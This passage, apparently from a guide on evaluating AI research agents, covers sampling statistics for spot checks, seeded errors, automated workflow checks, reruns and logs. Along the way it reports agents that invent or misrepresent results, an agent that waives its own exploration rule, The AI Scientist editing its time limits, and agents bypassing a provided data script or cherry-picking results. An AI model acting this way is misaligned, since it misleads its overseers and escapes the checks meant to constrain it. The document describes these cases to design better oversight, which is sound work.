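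A fourteenth paper, from another journal, reports that a population of old stars at the centre of the Milky Way has a spread of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The agents reproduced the general finding but not the number. Wang and colleagues identified three open choices: which stars to include (three options), whether to leave out the region near the plane of the galaxy (two), and whether to correct a small known bias in the measured distances (two). They fixed all 12 combinations in advance and ran each one. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one combination gave about 2.70. A narrow test against the published number would have failed the other eleven. As in AutoMat's 0.89 case, a match would not have shown that the agent understood the method.

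The paper included the distance correction, and the agents had read it, but they had not realised that it belonged in the later calculation. An experienced astronomer would probably have seen this. Whether a specification is complete enough can therefore depend on who reads it.

The count of eleven needs some caution. A single open choice puts a paper on the list, and astronomy may not be typical. Some of the ambiguities in the appendix look like damage from converting the papers to text, such as a particle count of "1,0243", which is almost certainly 1,024³. Wang and colleagues say they did not count unresolved items of this kind as confirmed. Their preprint still has blanks where the model names and the number of runs should be.

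Larger counts from other fields suggest that missing detail is common but often isn't the main obstacle. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) classified 420 claims from 20 papers that agents had failed to reproduce. It attributes 11.2 percent of the failures to incompletely specified analyses, 11.4 percent to the agents' own errors, and 59.8 percent to problems with the data, mostly because the data were unavailable. Without data, an agent can't get far enough to discover an ambiguous step. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) found that agents could recover a large share of social-science results from the text and data alone, and that many of the remaining discrepancies came from missing details.

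All these papers describe finished work, and their authors knew which steps had mattered. Someone writing criteria before the work starts has less information.

### Waiting for the outcome

Even a clear aim may be useless as a test if the result comes too late. Gottweis and colleagues could grade the co-scientist's hypothesis immediately only because the experiments were already finished. They note that validating a new hypothesis can take decades. A laboratory that has to choose between two agents this month needs an earlier signal, such as a reviewer's score or a quick measurement.

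The TabPFN question is itself about an earlier signal, because people who use these models often learn the correct answers late or never and so can't measure accuracy directly. Established tests raise an alarm when new data differs from old data. But rescaling a column also makes the data differ, without necessarily harming the predictions, and people ignore the alarms after enough false ones. The agent's own detector was also weak at telling harmful changes from harmless ones in real data, scoring only 0.60 where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.76 on synthetic changes.

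When a laboratory picks the version of an agent with the highest score, that score tends to overstate the version's quality. Suppose the laboratory tries 20 versions of the gene agent and picks the one with the highest early score. Each score is the sum of the version's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score will average about 2.6, but its true quality will average only about 1.3, and the other half of the score is error. If the laboratory could pick by true quality instead, the winner's true quality would average about 1.9.

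More measurements reduce luck, but they don't help when an agent can raise the signal without doing better work. For example, the biologist could measure the listed genes again in RNA left over from the same dishes, which might take a day instead of twenty weeks. This catches sequencing errors, but if the solvent caused the response, the genes will pass every time. An agent tuned to pass this check would learn to list genes with large, stable changes, whatever caused them.

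The biologist can record how each gene did on the quick check and at the bench. She should also follow up a few genes that failed the quick check, because otherwise she won't learn how many good ones it discards. The record shows how well the quick check predicts bench results only for the agent it was made with. If she later tunes the agent to the quick check, the check may no longer predict those results as well.

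AI reviews are another early signal, and their results in the shadow evaluations were mixed. The agents' own review subagents never accepted a draft, but they usually returned a "Weak Reject", which is milder than the experts' verdicts. Because both papers were bad, it is unclear whether the subagents recognise quality or reject everything. One free external tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

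### Criteria that change with the work

Criteria can still apply to the process. Kirgis and colleagues tried this after pilot runs in which the agents had settled on an approach too early. They told the agents to explore for 48 hours before starting to write, but let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The TabPFN agent committed to its main finding 40 hours ahead of its plan. An agent should not control exemptions from a rule meant to restrain it. A minimum number of hours is also a poor measure of exploration, because an agent can spend them all on one idea.

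A rule about when the agent may drop an idea would be closer to the problem. Suppose an idea has a 50 percent chance of being right, and the agent tests it with an experiment that detects a real effect 30 percent of the time and reports a false one 5 percent of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is

0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42,

so the agent has learned almost nothing. If the experiment would detect a real effect 90 percent of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to about 10 percent. The criterion could require the agent to state, before each experiment, how large an effect would matter and how likely the experiment is to detect it. A program can check that the calculation is there, though an expert has to judge whether the effect size makes sense. The rule would not have rescued the TabPFN paper by itself. Its reviewer knew from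 experience that the signals the agent had rejected don't work.

One process rule that did work was the instruction for main agents to double-check their subagents. The main agents caught all five cases in which the log review found subagents inventing or misrepresenting results.

*Staged approval* divides the work into parts and sets the criteria for each part only when the previous one is finished. For the question of how the drug works, it could look like this:

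| Stage | Agreed before the stage | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | A budget, at least three rival explanations, and the result that would rule out each | The biologist picks an explanation, asks for others, or stops |
| Develop | A prediction that the rival explanations don't share, and a way to test it | The biologist approves a full contract for the last stage |
| Confirm | That contract, applied to new dishes | Accept, reject or inconclusive |

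The criteria for a stage may draw on everything seen so far, but the final criteria must apply to data that nobody has seen. If the agent tries 40 wrong explanations on the old dishes, each with a 5 percent chance of appearing to fit, about two will pass by luck. Each of those has the same 5 percent chance of passing a test on new dishes, so on average 0.1 wrong explanations will pass both tests. If the agent tests the two again on the old dishes instead, both may pass.

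A log should record each change of plan within a stage, the reason for it, and which results the agent had already seen. The last item matters most, because it lets a reader distinguish a change made on principle from one made to save a favoured result. But a log doesn't correct a bad decision. The TabPFN agent was open about its negative result, and its reviewer praised its honesty but still gave it the lowest possible score. Somebody with the authority to send the agent back has to read the log while there is still time to redo the work. It is uncertain whether that would have helped here, because both agents mostly responded to critical AI reviews by adding caveats.

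At the end of a stage, experts can grade the work with a *rubric*, a list of qualities to score separately. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations used the conference's form, which covers quality, clarity, significance and originality. Rubrics can be far more detailed when the answer is known. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (Abram, 2026) describes PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. It divides the work into 8,316 separately graded parts, about 416 per paper, and the papers' original authors helped write the rubrics. For an open question, nobody can write such a detailed list in advance, and a rubric that names only general qualities leaves more to the reviewer's judgment. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees reviewed the same conference submissions and disagreed on about a quarter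 of the decisions. A laboratory should therefore get at least two independent reviews, preferably one of them from someone with no answer of their own to defend.

### Can everything important be made checkable?

An engineer might object that all of this only reflects a lack of effort, and that people can make anything important checkable if they work at it. The TabPFN question partly supports this objection. A tester could collect tables on which the loss of accuracy is known, hide them from the agent, and score every alarm. This test would have revealed the weak performance on real data without an expert. Abram recommends a similar approach for physics, using generated problems that are hard to solve but easy to verify.

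The reviewer asked for experiments on more real datasets, which is easy to turn into a criterion. But he added that they would not raise his score unless the paper had a new detection method, which is hard to specify in advance. In the rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a real dataset of the right kind, but Kirgis and colleagues still found no novel contribution in the resulting work.

A check can also replace the question with an easier one. Abram proposes hiding a paper's suggestions for future research, asking a system for its own, and counting how many of the authors' suggestions it lists. A program could do the scoring, but it would give no credit for an idea better than any of the authors'. Abram points out the same problem in replication tests, where a system fails if it gets a different result because it found a real error in the paper.

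The effort of designing a check also tends to come too late. To check the claim that no detector can use the model's internals, a tester needs either a proof or a good idea of which signals are still untried, and finding either is most of the research. The check can then be reused for later questions of the same kind, which helps a laboratory that runs the same analysis on fifty drugs much more than one that asks each question only once.

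## How much does a spot check tell you, and how can sampling be improved?

A laboratory that uses the gene agent on fifty drugs gets up to fifty lists of twenty genes, or 1,000 entries. Nobody can write a test for every possible error, so the biologist reads some of the entries herself. She can check each one against the count table to see whether the gene's activity rose or fell as the agent reported. How much she learns about the entries she doesn't read depends on how many she reads, how she picks them, and how many errors she notices.

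### Twenty entries out of a thousand

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 entries are wrong, for instance because they give "up" for a gene that went down. If the biologist picks 20 entries at random, her chance of meeting at least one error is about

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18.

Suppose a reviewer checks 20 randomly chosen entries from a batch of 1,000, of which 10 are wrong. More than four times in five, she will find no errors. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, she would have to check 258 entries. That number hardly depends on batch size, rising only to 294 for 10,000 entries with the same error rate. A rule such as "check 2 percent" is therefore far too weak for a small batch.

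These figures assume that she recognises every wrong entry she looks at. If she notices only 60 percent of them, her chance of catching one falls from 18 to about 11 percent, and she would need to check about 430 entries instead of 258. She can also conclude less from a clean result. If she recognises every error, 20 clean entries are compatible with an error rate of up to 13.9 percent, the same limit as for 20 clean runs. If she notices only 60 percent of errors, the limit rises to 13.9/0.6, or about 23 percent.

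### Convenient samples and shared errors

The arithmetic works only for a random sample. A biologist in a hurry will probably check the genes she knows, because those take the least time. If she knows 300 of the genes and all ten errors are among the other 700, she could check every familiar gene and find no errors. This is plausible because a faulty identifier database is more likely to garble obscure names than well-known ones.

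The agent may also have selected which results to report before the reviewer sees any. Ding and colleagues list picking a result afterwards from many attempts as one of the ways an AI scientist's claim can mislead. A sample of finished reports won't include the discarded attempts, so the laboratory should sample from a log of all runs, including the abandoned ones.

All the entries from one run can also share an error. Suppose one of the fifty scripts reversed every direction, so that all 20 entries for that drug are wrong and the other 980 are right. The chance of finding an error then depends heavily on which scripts the checked entries come from.

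| What the biologist checks | Chance of meeting an error |
|---|---|
| All 20 entries on one randomly chosen list | 2% |
| 20 entries drawn at random from the 1,000 | 33.5% |
| One entry from each of 20 randomly chosen lists | 40% |
| One entry from each of the 50 lists | 100% |

For errors of this kind, reading one list from top to bottom gives a sample of one, even though it feels thorough. The biologist should spread her checks over as many runs as possible. When she finds an error, she should read the rest of that run.

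Different runs can also share errors. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, reports that agents in its AI scientist benchmark sometimes inspected earlier attempts when old logs were visible. An agent that copies from an old log can copy the log's mistakes, so entries from different runs may not be independent evidence. ARIA isolated the runs to prevent this.

### How many errors do reviewers notice?

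The 60 percent figure was invented, but medical journals have measured real detection rates by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many their reviewers report. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee et al., 1998) sent 420 reviewers an accepted paper altered to have eight areas of weakness. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two.

Schroter and colleagues reported a larger trial in 2008. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, a journal asked 607 reviewers to take part and gave them three altered papers with nine major errors each. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers and peer review, reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine errors, depending on the paper. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, which should have made them more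 careful than usual.

Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback had no effect on the quality of reviews, although the trials varied a lot and the estimate was imprecise. It also reports that in one trial, trained and untrained reviewers both averaged just under two hours per paper.

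Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials. But a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may not list the rest, so all of these counts probably understate what reviewers noticed. If reviewers actually notice 30 percent of errors, the biologist's check of 20 entries has about a 6 percent chance of catching an error.

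A person checking an agent's work often has the code and data, which should help. In the SciConBench study, two doctors disagreed on 31 percent of the facts they labelled. If each fact has one correct label, at least one doctor was wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates average at least 15 percent. That gives a rough lower limit on the errors people make with AI-written text, but it doesn't show how many errors they miss. To measure that, somebody would have to plant errors in agents' reports, as the journals did with manuscripts.

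### A sampled audit of an AI scientist

Kosmos, an AI scientist from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, so nobody will check all of it. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts judge a sample.

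The evaluation used 102 statements from three reports, sorted by origin: data analysis, the literature, or an interpretation combining the two. Experts marked each statement as supported or refuted without seeing the code or papers behind it. For data statements, they had to redo the analysis, and for literature statements, they had to search for support. Overall, 79.4 percent of the statements were accurate. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the paper gives for each type. The intervals use the Wilson formula, as for repeated runs.

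| Origin of the statement | Supported | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

This is much better than a spot check because somebody defined the sample, the judges worked without seeing the original analysis, and the result is quantitative. The judges also caught silent failures. In one statement about mice, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation, but the expert found that it had apparently mixed up values between animals and that the correct correlation wasn't significant.

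The intervals are still too narrow because they treat the 102 statements as independent. About 34 come from each report, and statements in the same report share data and code. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of statements per report and ρ is the correlation between statements in the same report. If ρ is only 0.05, the divisor is 2.65, so the 102 statements provide about as much information as 38 independent ones, and the overall interval widens to between 64 and 89 percent. No formula corrects for the choice of reports. Mitchener and colleagues call the three reports "representative", and the instructions to the experts describe the statements as a random sample, but the company chose the reports.

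Two of the rules also favoured Kosmos. When an expert answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it or added information and asked again, so a badly written statement could still count as accurate. For interpretations, the experts had to assume that the underlying results were correct and judge only whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference. Analyses were right 85.5 percent of the time and interpretations 57.9 percent, so if an interpretation rests on one analysis, the chance that both are right is only about 50 percent (0.855 × 0.579).

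Mitchener and colleagues say that an average report contains three or four accounts of a discovery, each with 25 claims. Even if the 79.4 percent accuracy figure is right, about five of every 25 claims would be wrong. A small check is therefore informative, because three claims picked at random would include a wrong one about half the time.

The company opened Kosmos to users the day it announced the system (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025, *Kosmos*). Soon afterwards, in *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation and cancer by comparing the genes it had proposed with thousands of random ones. They judged one hypothesis supported, one uncertain and one false.

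The false hypothesis linked the activity of five DNA-repair genes to how strongly cells respond to radiation, and 76 percent of random gene sets did at least as well. But the data covered only four cell lines. The test counted correlations in either direction, and with four cell lines a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the rank order occurs by chance about 8 percent of the time, so the test could hardly have confirmed the hypothesis even if it were true. The supported hypothesis concerned a gene called CDO1, which predicted part of the response of breast cancer cells better than all but 0.4 percent of random genes. (A second gene in the same hypothesis did no better than many random ones.) But Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data as Kosmos. Among 20,000 genes, about 80 would do as well as CDO1, and a system that searches the data for strong correlations will naturally report one of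 them. One success in three is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 6 to 79 percent.

None of the company's later publications repeats the audit of statements, so the 79.4 percent describes the system as it was in late 2025. White, Skarlinski and Hinks (2026), in *Announcing Edison Advances*, say they want to understand what mistakes AI scientists make, and present a model for reading molecule diagrams that staff built with Kosmos. Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* scores models on set tasks in biology and other sciences. Edison Scientific has announced that Pfizer will use Kosmos across its drug research.

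### Reading where errors are likely or expensive

In the Kosmos audit, 42 percent of interpretations and 15 percent of data statements were wrong. A reviewer with an hour would find more errors by checking interpretations, which also take less time to judge. *Stratified sampling* uses such differences by dividing the outputs into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each.

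One sensible way to form the strata is by the consequences of an error. The biologist will spend about a week at the bench on each gene she follows up, so those entries deserve more checks than the ones she will only file away. Another way is by novelty, since an entry that contradicts everything known about a drug may be a discovery, but a swapped label is often more likely.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 entries are surprising and contain 6 of the 10 errors, while the 900 routine entries contain the other 4. If the biologist checks 15 surprising entries and 5 routine ones, her sample has a 64 percent chance of including at least one error, compared with 18 percent when she spread the 20 checks evenly over all 1,000 entries.

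She can't then simply divide errors by checks, because she has deliberately looked where errors are common. One error among the 15 surprising entries and none among the 5 routine ones would give 1/20, which suggests 50 errors in the whole batch. The correct estimate scales up each stratum separately:

100 × 1/15 + 900 × 0/5 ≈ 7.

This estimate is also unreliable. If the one error had been among the five routine entries checked, the estimate would have been 900 × 1/5 = 180 errors. Five checks are enough to monitor the routine entries but too few to estimate their error rate.

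Within each stratum, a program should draw entries at random, and only after the agent has finished. An agent that can find out which entries will be checked has a reason to take more care with those than with the rest.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories face a similar problem with deliveries of parts, and many use *acceptance sampling*. An inspector takes a random sample of fixed size, counts the defects, and accepts the batch if there are no more than a number set beforehand. Suppose the laboratory checks 50 entries and accepts a batch with at most one error. If a proportion *p* of the entries is wrong, the batch passes with probability

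(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ + 50*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹.

The first term is the chance of no errors in the sample and the second is the chance of exactly one. The table also shows what happens when the reviewer overlooks some errors.

| Entries that are wrong | Passes if the reviewer notices all errors | Notices 60% | Notices 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| 2% | 74% | 88% | 96% |
| 5% | 28% | 56% | 83% |
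| 10% | 3% | 19% | 56% |

A reviewer who catches every error can distinguish batches with 1 percent wrong entries from batches with 10 percent quite well. A reviewer who catches about 30 percent of errors, as in the journal trials, passes more than half of the batches with 10 percent wrong entries. Better tools or more time per entry may help such a reviewer more than a larger sample.

A stricter rule isn't always better, because it also rejects more batches with few errors. If the laboratory accepted only batches with no errors in the sample, it would reject a batch with 1 percent errors about four times in ten. A rule also works only if the laboratory sticks to it. If the laboratory draws a new sample every time a batch fails, a batch with 5 percent errors has a 63 percent chance of passing within three tries.

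If the sample takes one entry from each of the fifty lists, the run that reversed every direction contributes exactly one error, and the batch passes with 20 wrong entries in it. This is another reason to read the rest of any run in which an error turns up, even if the batch has passed.

### Estimating what the reviewer missed

The laboratory can measure what share of errors its reviewer catches by planting known errors, called *seeded errors*, in the material under review, as the journals did. Suppose a colleague plants 20 in a batch of gene reports, and the biologist finds 12 of them, along with 9 real errors. She caught 12/20, or 60 percent, of the seeded errors. If she caught the same share of the real ones, the batch had about 9/0.6 = 15 real errors, and about 6 are still in the reports.

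The estimate is rough. She caught 12 of 20 seeded errors, so the 95 percent interval for her catch rate runs from 39 to 78 percent. Since she found nine real errors, that implies a total of 12 to 23, without accounting for chance variation in the number she found. More seeded errors would narrow the range.

Its weak point is that it also assumes seeded and real errors are equally hard to find. If a colleague plants typing errors, the biologist will catch nearly all of them, and the colleague will conclude that few errors remain. But an agent that compares the wrong two groups can still produce a consistent, well-written report, so she may miss that error. If she catches only 30 percent of real errors, there are 30 of them, not 15. The best seeds are probably mistakes the agent made in earlier runs. Somebody must also keep a list of the seeds and remove every one before anyone uses the reports.

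Two reviewers can produce an estimate without planting anything. They read the same reports separately and then compare notes. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, so she seems to catch about half of all errors. Her 10 errors are then half of the total, which makes about 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

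The calculation works only if the reviewers work independently, all errors are about equally easy to find, and everything the reviewers list really is an error. The second condition is rarely true. Suppose there are 10 obvious errors, each of which a reviewer finds 90 percent of the time, and 20 subtle ones that each reviewer finds 10 percent of the time. Each reviewer would find about 11 errors, with about 8.3 in common, so the formula would give 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15, when the true number is 30. Reviewers who agree closely may just be finding the same easy errors.

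False alarms make the estimate too high, because two reviewers seldom report the same one. If 4 of the first reviewer's 12 errors and 4 of the second's 10 were false alarms, all outside the shared 6, removing them would lower the estimate from 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 to 8 × 6 / 6 = 8. So someone has to confirm each reported error before calculating the estimate.

This matters most when the reviewers are language models. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1 percent of them, and only 6.1 percent of the errors it reported were among the 91. Models rarely found the same errors again across eight runs. With so little overlap and so many false alarms, the two-reviewer formula would give a huge and nearly meaningless estimate. Models have improved a lot since o3, but a laboratory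 can measure how well its own AI reviewer performs by planting errors for it too.

### When is a spot check enough?

How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on how much work an undetected error would cause. Suppose the biologist takes five minutes to check an entry and 1 percent of entries are wrong. She then spends about 500 minutes for every error she comes across, or about 14 hours for every error she notices if she catches 60 percent of them. If an error would take ten minutes to fix later, that isn't worthwhile, and she can just look quickly at a few entries to make sure nothing is badly wrong. If an error would lead to a week of work at the bench, checking is worthwhile, and she should check every gene she plans to follow up, not a sample.

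A spot check can also be the only practical option when the outputs differ too much to be judged by the same criteria. One set of criteria can cover fifty gene lists, but probably not fifty open-ended reports on how different drugs work. For those reports, carefully reading a few chosen at random is better than using a score that doesn't fit any of them.

Reading a few outputs is most useful early on, when nobody yet knows what kinds of failure to look for. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a team that labelled every step of 619 scientific reasoning tasks done by agents. In 68 percent of the tasks, the agent ignored evidence at least once. A laboratory could discover a failure that common by reading far fewer traces. Three random traces would include an example 97 percent of the time, and a reader who notices only 30 percent of the examples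 would have a 90 percent chance of spotting at least one after reading ten traces.

The same ten traces would almost certainly not include a failure that happens in one run in a hundred, and they are too few to estimate precisely how common a failure is. But once somebody has seen and described a new kind of failure, the laboratory can add a test case for it, plant it as a seeded error, or have a program look for it in every run.

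## What can be checked on every run instead of on a sample?

People check only a sample because an expert's time is scarce. The laboratory has enough computer time to run some checks on every gene list, so it can keep the expert for whatever those checks can't judge.

### Checks inside the workflow

The cheapest checks compare two things that must agree. For the gene agent, a program could make these six on every run:

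| Step | Check | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Read the files | Both input files still have the checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) recorded before the run | Altered or exchanged data |
| Join the tables | The same twelve dish names appear once in each table | A missing or duplicated row |
| Count fragments | Every dish has at least 5 million fragments or is on the list of dropped dishes | A weak dish left in the analysis |
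| Translate identifiers | Translated and untranslated identifiers add up to the number sent | The database that stops after 500 |
| Compare groups | The two groups in the test are the treated and the untreated dishes | The comparison of the two days |
| Write the report | Each number in the text appears in an output file | Invented results |

None of these checks requires biological judgement during the run. The workflow should stop at the first failure, because later steps would turn the bad input into a result that looks valid.

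Simple checks on every run would catch some mistakes that people overlook. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes faults in statistical analyses that an AI reviewer found and human reviewers missed. In each case, the code ran without an error. Some analyses silently dropped observations or read the data in reverse chronological order. Others ran the main calculation on simulated data instead of the real data. A row count, a comparison of dates and a checksum would have exposed these faults. The error in a program that used 365 trading days a year instead of about 252 is harder to catch, because someone has to supply the right number first.

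If every number is recorded with its unit, a program can also check units on every run and reject comparisons between mismatched ones. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a project that reran papers from the machine-learning conference ICML. One rerun compared running times in different units, and the organisers had to withdraw a claim that the paper's result was wrong.

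Range checks are less certain than counts, since an unexpected value may be right. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes how chemist Sebastian Pios's AI model kept giving boiling points that differed from those in a standard reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, but the original literature showed that the errors were in the database. A workflow that replaced odd values with reference values would have spread those errors, so it should refer odd values to a person. The limits also have to be wide, because the false alarms from many checks add up.

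The agent must not be able to edit the checks. The AI Scientist changed its own time limits and used excessive storage, and Twist and colleagues conclude that such limits should be outside the agent's control. The gene laboratory could run its six checks from an account that the agent can't write to.

### Validating a tool once

The check on the groups matters most in this example and is the hardest to automate. The agent writes a new script in every run, and a program can't easily determine which dishes an unfamiliar script has compared.

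The laboratory could solve this with a fixed tool, a script around DESeq2 that takes the count table, the sample sheet and the name of the treatment column, and records which dishes it put in each group. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, compare such tools to a laboratory analyser, which technicians validate against reference standards and don't re-examine at every use. The gene laboratory can use its existing tables with planted changes and negative controls as reference standards. Once the tool has passed these tests, each run needs only a checksum to show that the agent used the validated version.

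Lotz and Wenzel add that validation assumes a fixed task and representative data. If the laboratory tested the tool on 3 to 12 dishes per group, the tool should refuse a table with only two per group. The laboratory also has to validate the tool again for each new version of DESeq2.

The agent's choice of tool and input remains unvalidated. If the agent names the processing day as the treatment column, a validated tool will correctly compare the two days instead of the treatments. The laboratory can catch this error automatically only because its contract states which dishes to compare. Lotz and Wenzel argue that no such criterion exists once an agent combines information from several databases or clinical systems, and that a person must then judge the combination. Recorded sources make this judgment quicker. Lotz and Wenzel describe a cancer-care system in which an agent calls image-analysis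 models and databases and names a source for each step, so a reader can check one step without reconstructing all of the reasoning.

An agent can also ignore the tool. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two AI research systems a script that loaded the full dataset. Both systems sometimes used only part of the data or generated their own. The gene tool should therefore write the results table itself, and the grader should accept no other table.

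### Linking claims to evidence

A claim-to-evidence link records which output file supports a statement, and which script and data produced that file. If the statement contains a number, a program can follow the link and check that the number matches the one in the file. But a link shows only where a statement came from, not whether it is correct. Every statement in the Kosmos reports cited code or a publication, and about a fifth were still wrong.

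Citations to the literature need closer checking. According to Lotz and Wenzel, models that search the web invent fewer references than models that don't. But in roughly a quarter to a half of their citations, the source exists and fits the topic but doesn't support the specific claim. A person or another model has to read the cited passage to check that it does.

Some claims can be checked by small programs. For example, "The drug activates this gene" becomes a test that the gene's change is positive and its corrected p-value is below the threshold. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) introduces ARATest, a system that turns research claims into such checks. It exposed two errors in papers, which the papers' authors confirmed. However, agents both wrote and reviewed the checks, and passing them doesn't guarantee that a claim is true.

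The result also depends on who lists the claims. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent turned each claim in a paper into a target and had to record evidence for it. All 158 targets across twelve runs matched, but repeated runs divided the same paper into targets differently. An agent that leaves out its weakest claim can get a perfect score. The laboratory should have a separate program or person extract the claims from the finished report.

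The particle-physics agents that contradicted their own numbers are a good test of how much links can check. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked coding agents whether the arrival times of light at a detector in ice can distinguish muons from electrons. The agents ran a physics simulation and reported their findings. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent's own data supported its result but not its explanation.

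One agent defended its choice of measure by claiming that muon light has a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own table gave 6.7. Linking the claim to the table would have exposed the contradiction.

Links would not have exposed the error in three other runs. Those agents measured the share of each event's light that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of that event's time span. At 10 metres, the share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper early burst. But an electron event delivered about eight times as much light, including a few late photons that stretched its time span, so nearly all the rest fell into the first quarter. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same data gave the opposite order, 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. The numbers in the text matched the output files, so a program comparing the two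 would have found nothing wrong.

Eulig proposes using the explanation to predict the result in a setting the agent didn't use to support it, such as another distance, and checking whether the prediction holds. This flagged four of the seven bad explanations. Recomputing with the fixed window flagged the other three, but this requires already knowing the right measure. Eulig, working alone, designed both checks after classifying the runs, so the detection rate of seven out of seven may not hold elsewhere. The checks can rule out an explanation but can't confirm one, since a wrong explanation may predict correctly at every setting tried.

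If the gene agent claims that the drug activates fat-storage genes "at any dose", those genes should also become more active at half the dose. Checking this takes minutes if the laboratory already has data at that dose. Otherwise it requires a new experiment, and the agent should limit its claim to the dose tested.

Range checks can miss errors in numbers that agents read off published figures. Twist and colleagues point out that once a wrong value is in a table, later programs process it without raising an error. If an agent misreads a logarithmic axis and records a dose of 3 instead of 30, both values may lie within the permitted range. A link to the exact figure at least lets a person check the recorded value against it in a few seconds.

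### Running the analysis again

Rerunning the script on a clean computer shows whether the reported table comes from the stated code and data. For a gene list, this takes minutes. The rerun exposes invented numbers, manual edits and results left over from an earlier version of the script, as long as somebody deletes the old output first. However, Dong and colleagues warn that a script may recreate a table by reading saved numbers.

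A successful rerun is weak evidence that the analysis was right, because a script with a mistake in its analysis will repeat the mistake. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 96 code repositories from autonomous research agents. The reported metrics were reproducible in 33, but in 8 of those the code did not support what the accompanying paper claimed about it.

A failed rerun is even harder to read, at least for other people's work. Researchers at SAI Labs had agents extract the main claims from 168 papers selected for talks at ICML 2026 and rerun the experiments where possible. Qazinform reports that 92 of the papers had at least five testable claims, and that the agents reproduced more than 80 percent of the claims in only eight. (The press accounts disagree about a further figure. In 34 papers the agents reproduced more than two claims according to Qazinform, and more than two in five according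 to Inc. Russia.)

The other 84 papers may still be sound, because agents often fail to reproduce a paper even when nothing is missing. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark of the same skill, the strongest agent reproduced only 41 percent of papers when the code, data and trained models were all available, and 12 percent without the code. Different attempts can also disagree. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports on an event where 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of them.

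Dong and colleagues measured how often a failed rerun means the authors should fix something. At the conference STAI-X 2026, an agent checked 133 tables and figures from 36 accepted papers, and unresolved problems would have kept a paper out of the proceedings. The authors had filled in a checklist stating, for each result, which command produces it, how closely the numbers should match, and what can't be reproduced. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 required no action from the authors. A check can fail because the data are restricted or the computation takes too long for the audit. Three of the 48 successful checks still called for a clarification or repair. Reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues the audit raised, although some results remained unverified.

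The gene laboratory is better placed than a conference to rerun an analysis because it has the data, the script and the computer. A failed rerun should therefore be rare, and it is always worth investigating.

A stronger check is to have a second agent redo the analysis from the report, which adds about one more run. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* gave agents only a description of a paper's methods and the original data, never the code or results, and used a program to compare their output with the published tables cell by cell. Suppose the gene agent reports comparing treated with untreated dishes, but its script compared the days. A second agent working from the report will produce a different list, and the mismatch reveals the fault. If the report also describes the wrong comparison, the lists will agree, but anyone who reads the methods against the contract can see the mistake.

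### What the logs reveal

If an agent tries forty analyses and reports the best one, that analysis will rerun perfectly. Only the log shows the other 39.

Luo and colleagues ran four experiments to look for problems of this kind in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that turn a task description into a finished paper. They invented a task that neither system could have seen in training, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. This let them control each dataset's difficulty and the score an honest method could reach.

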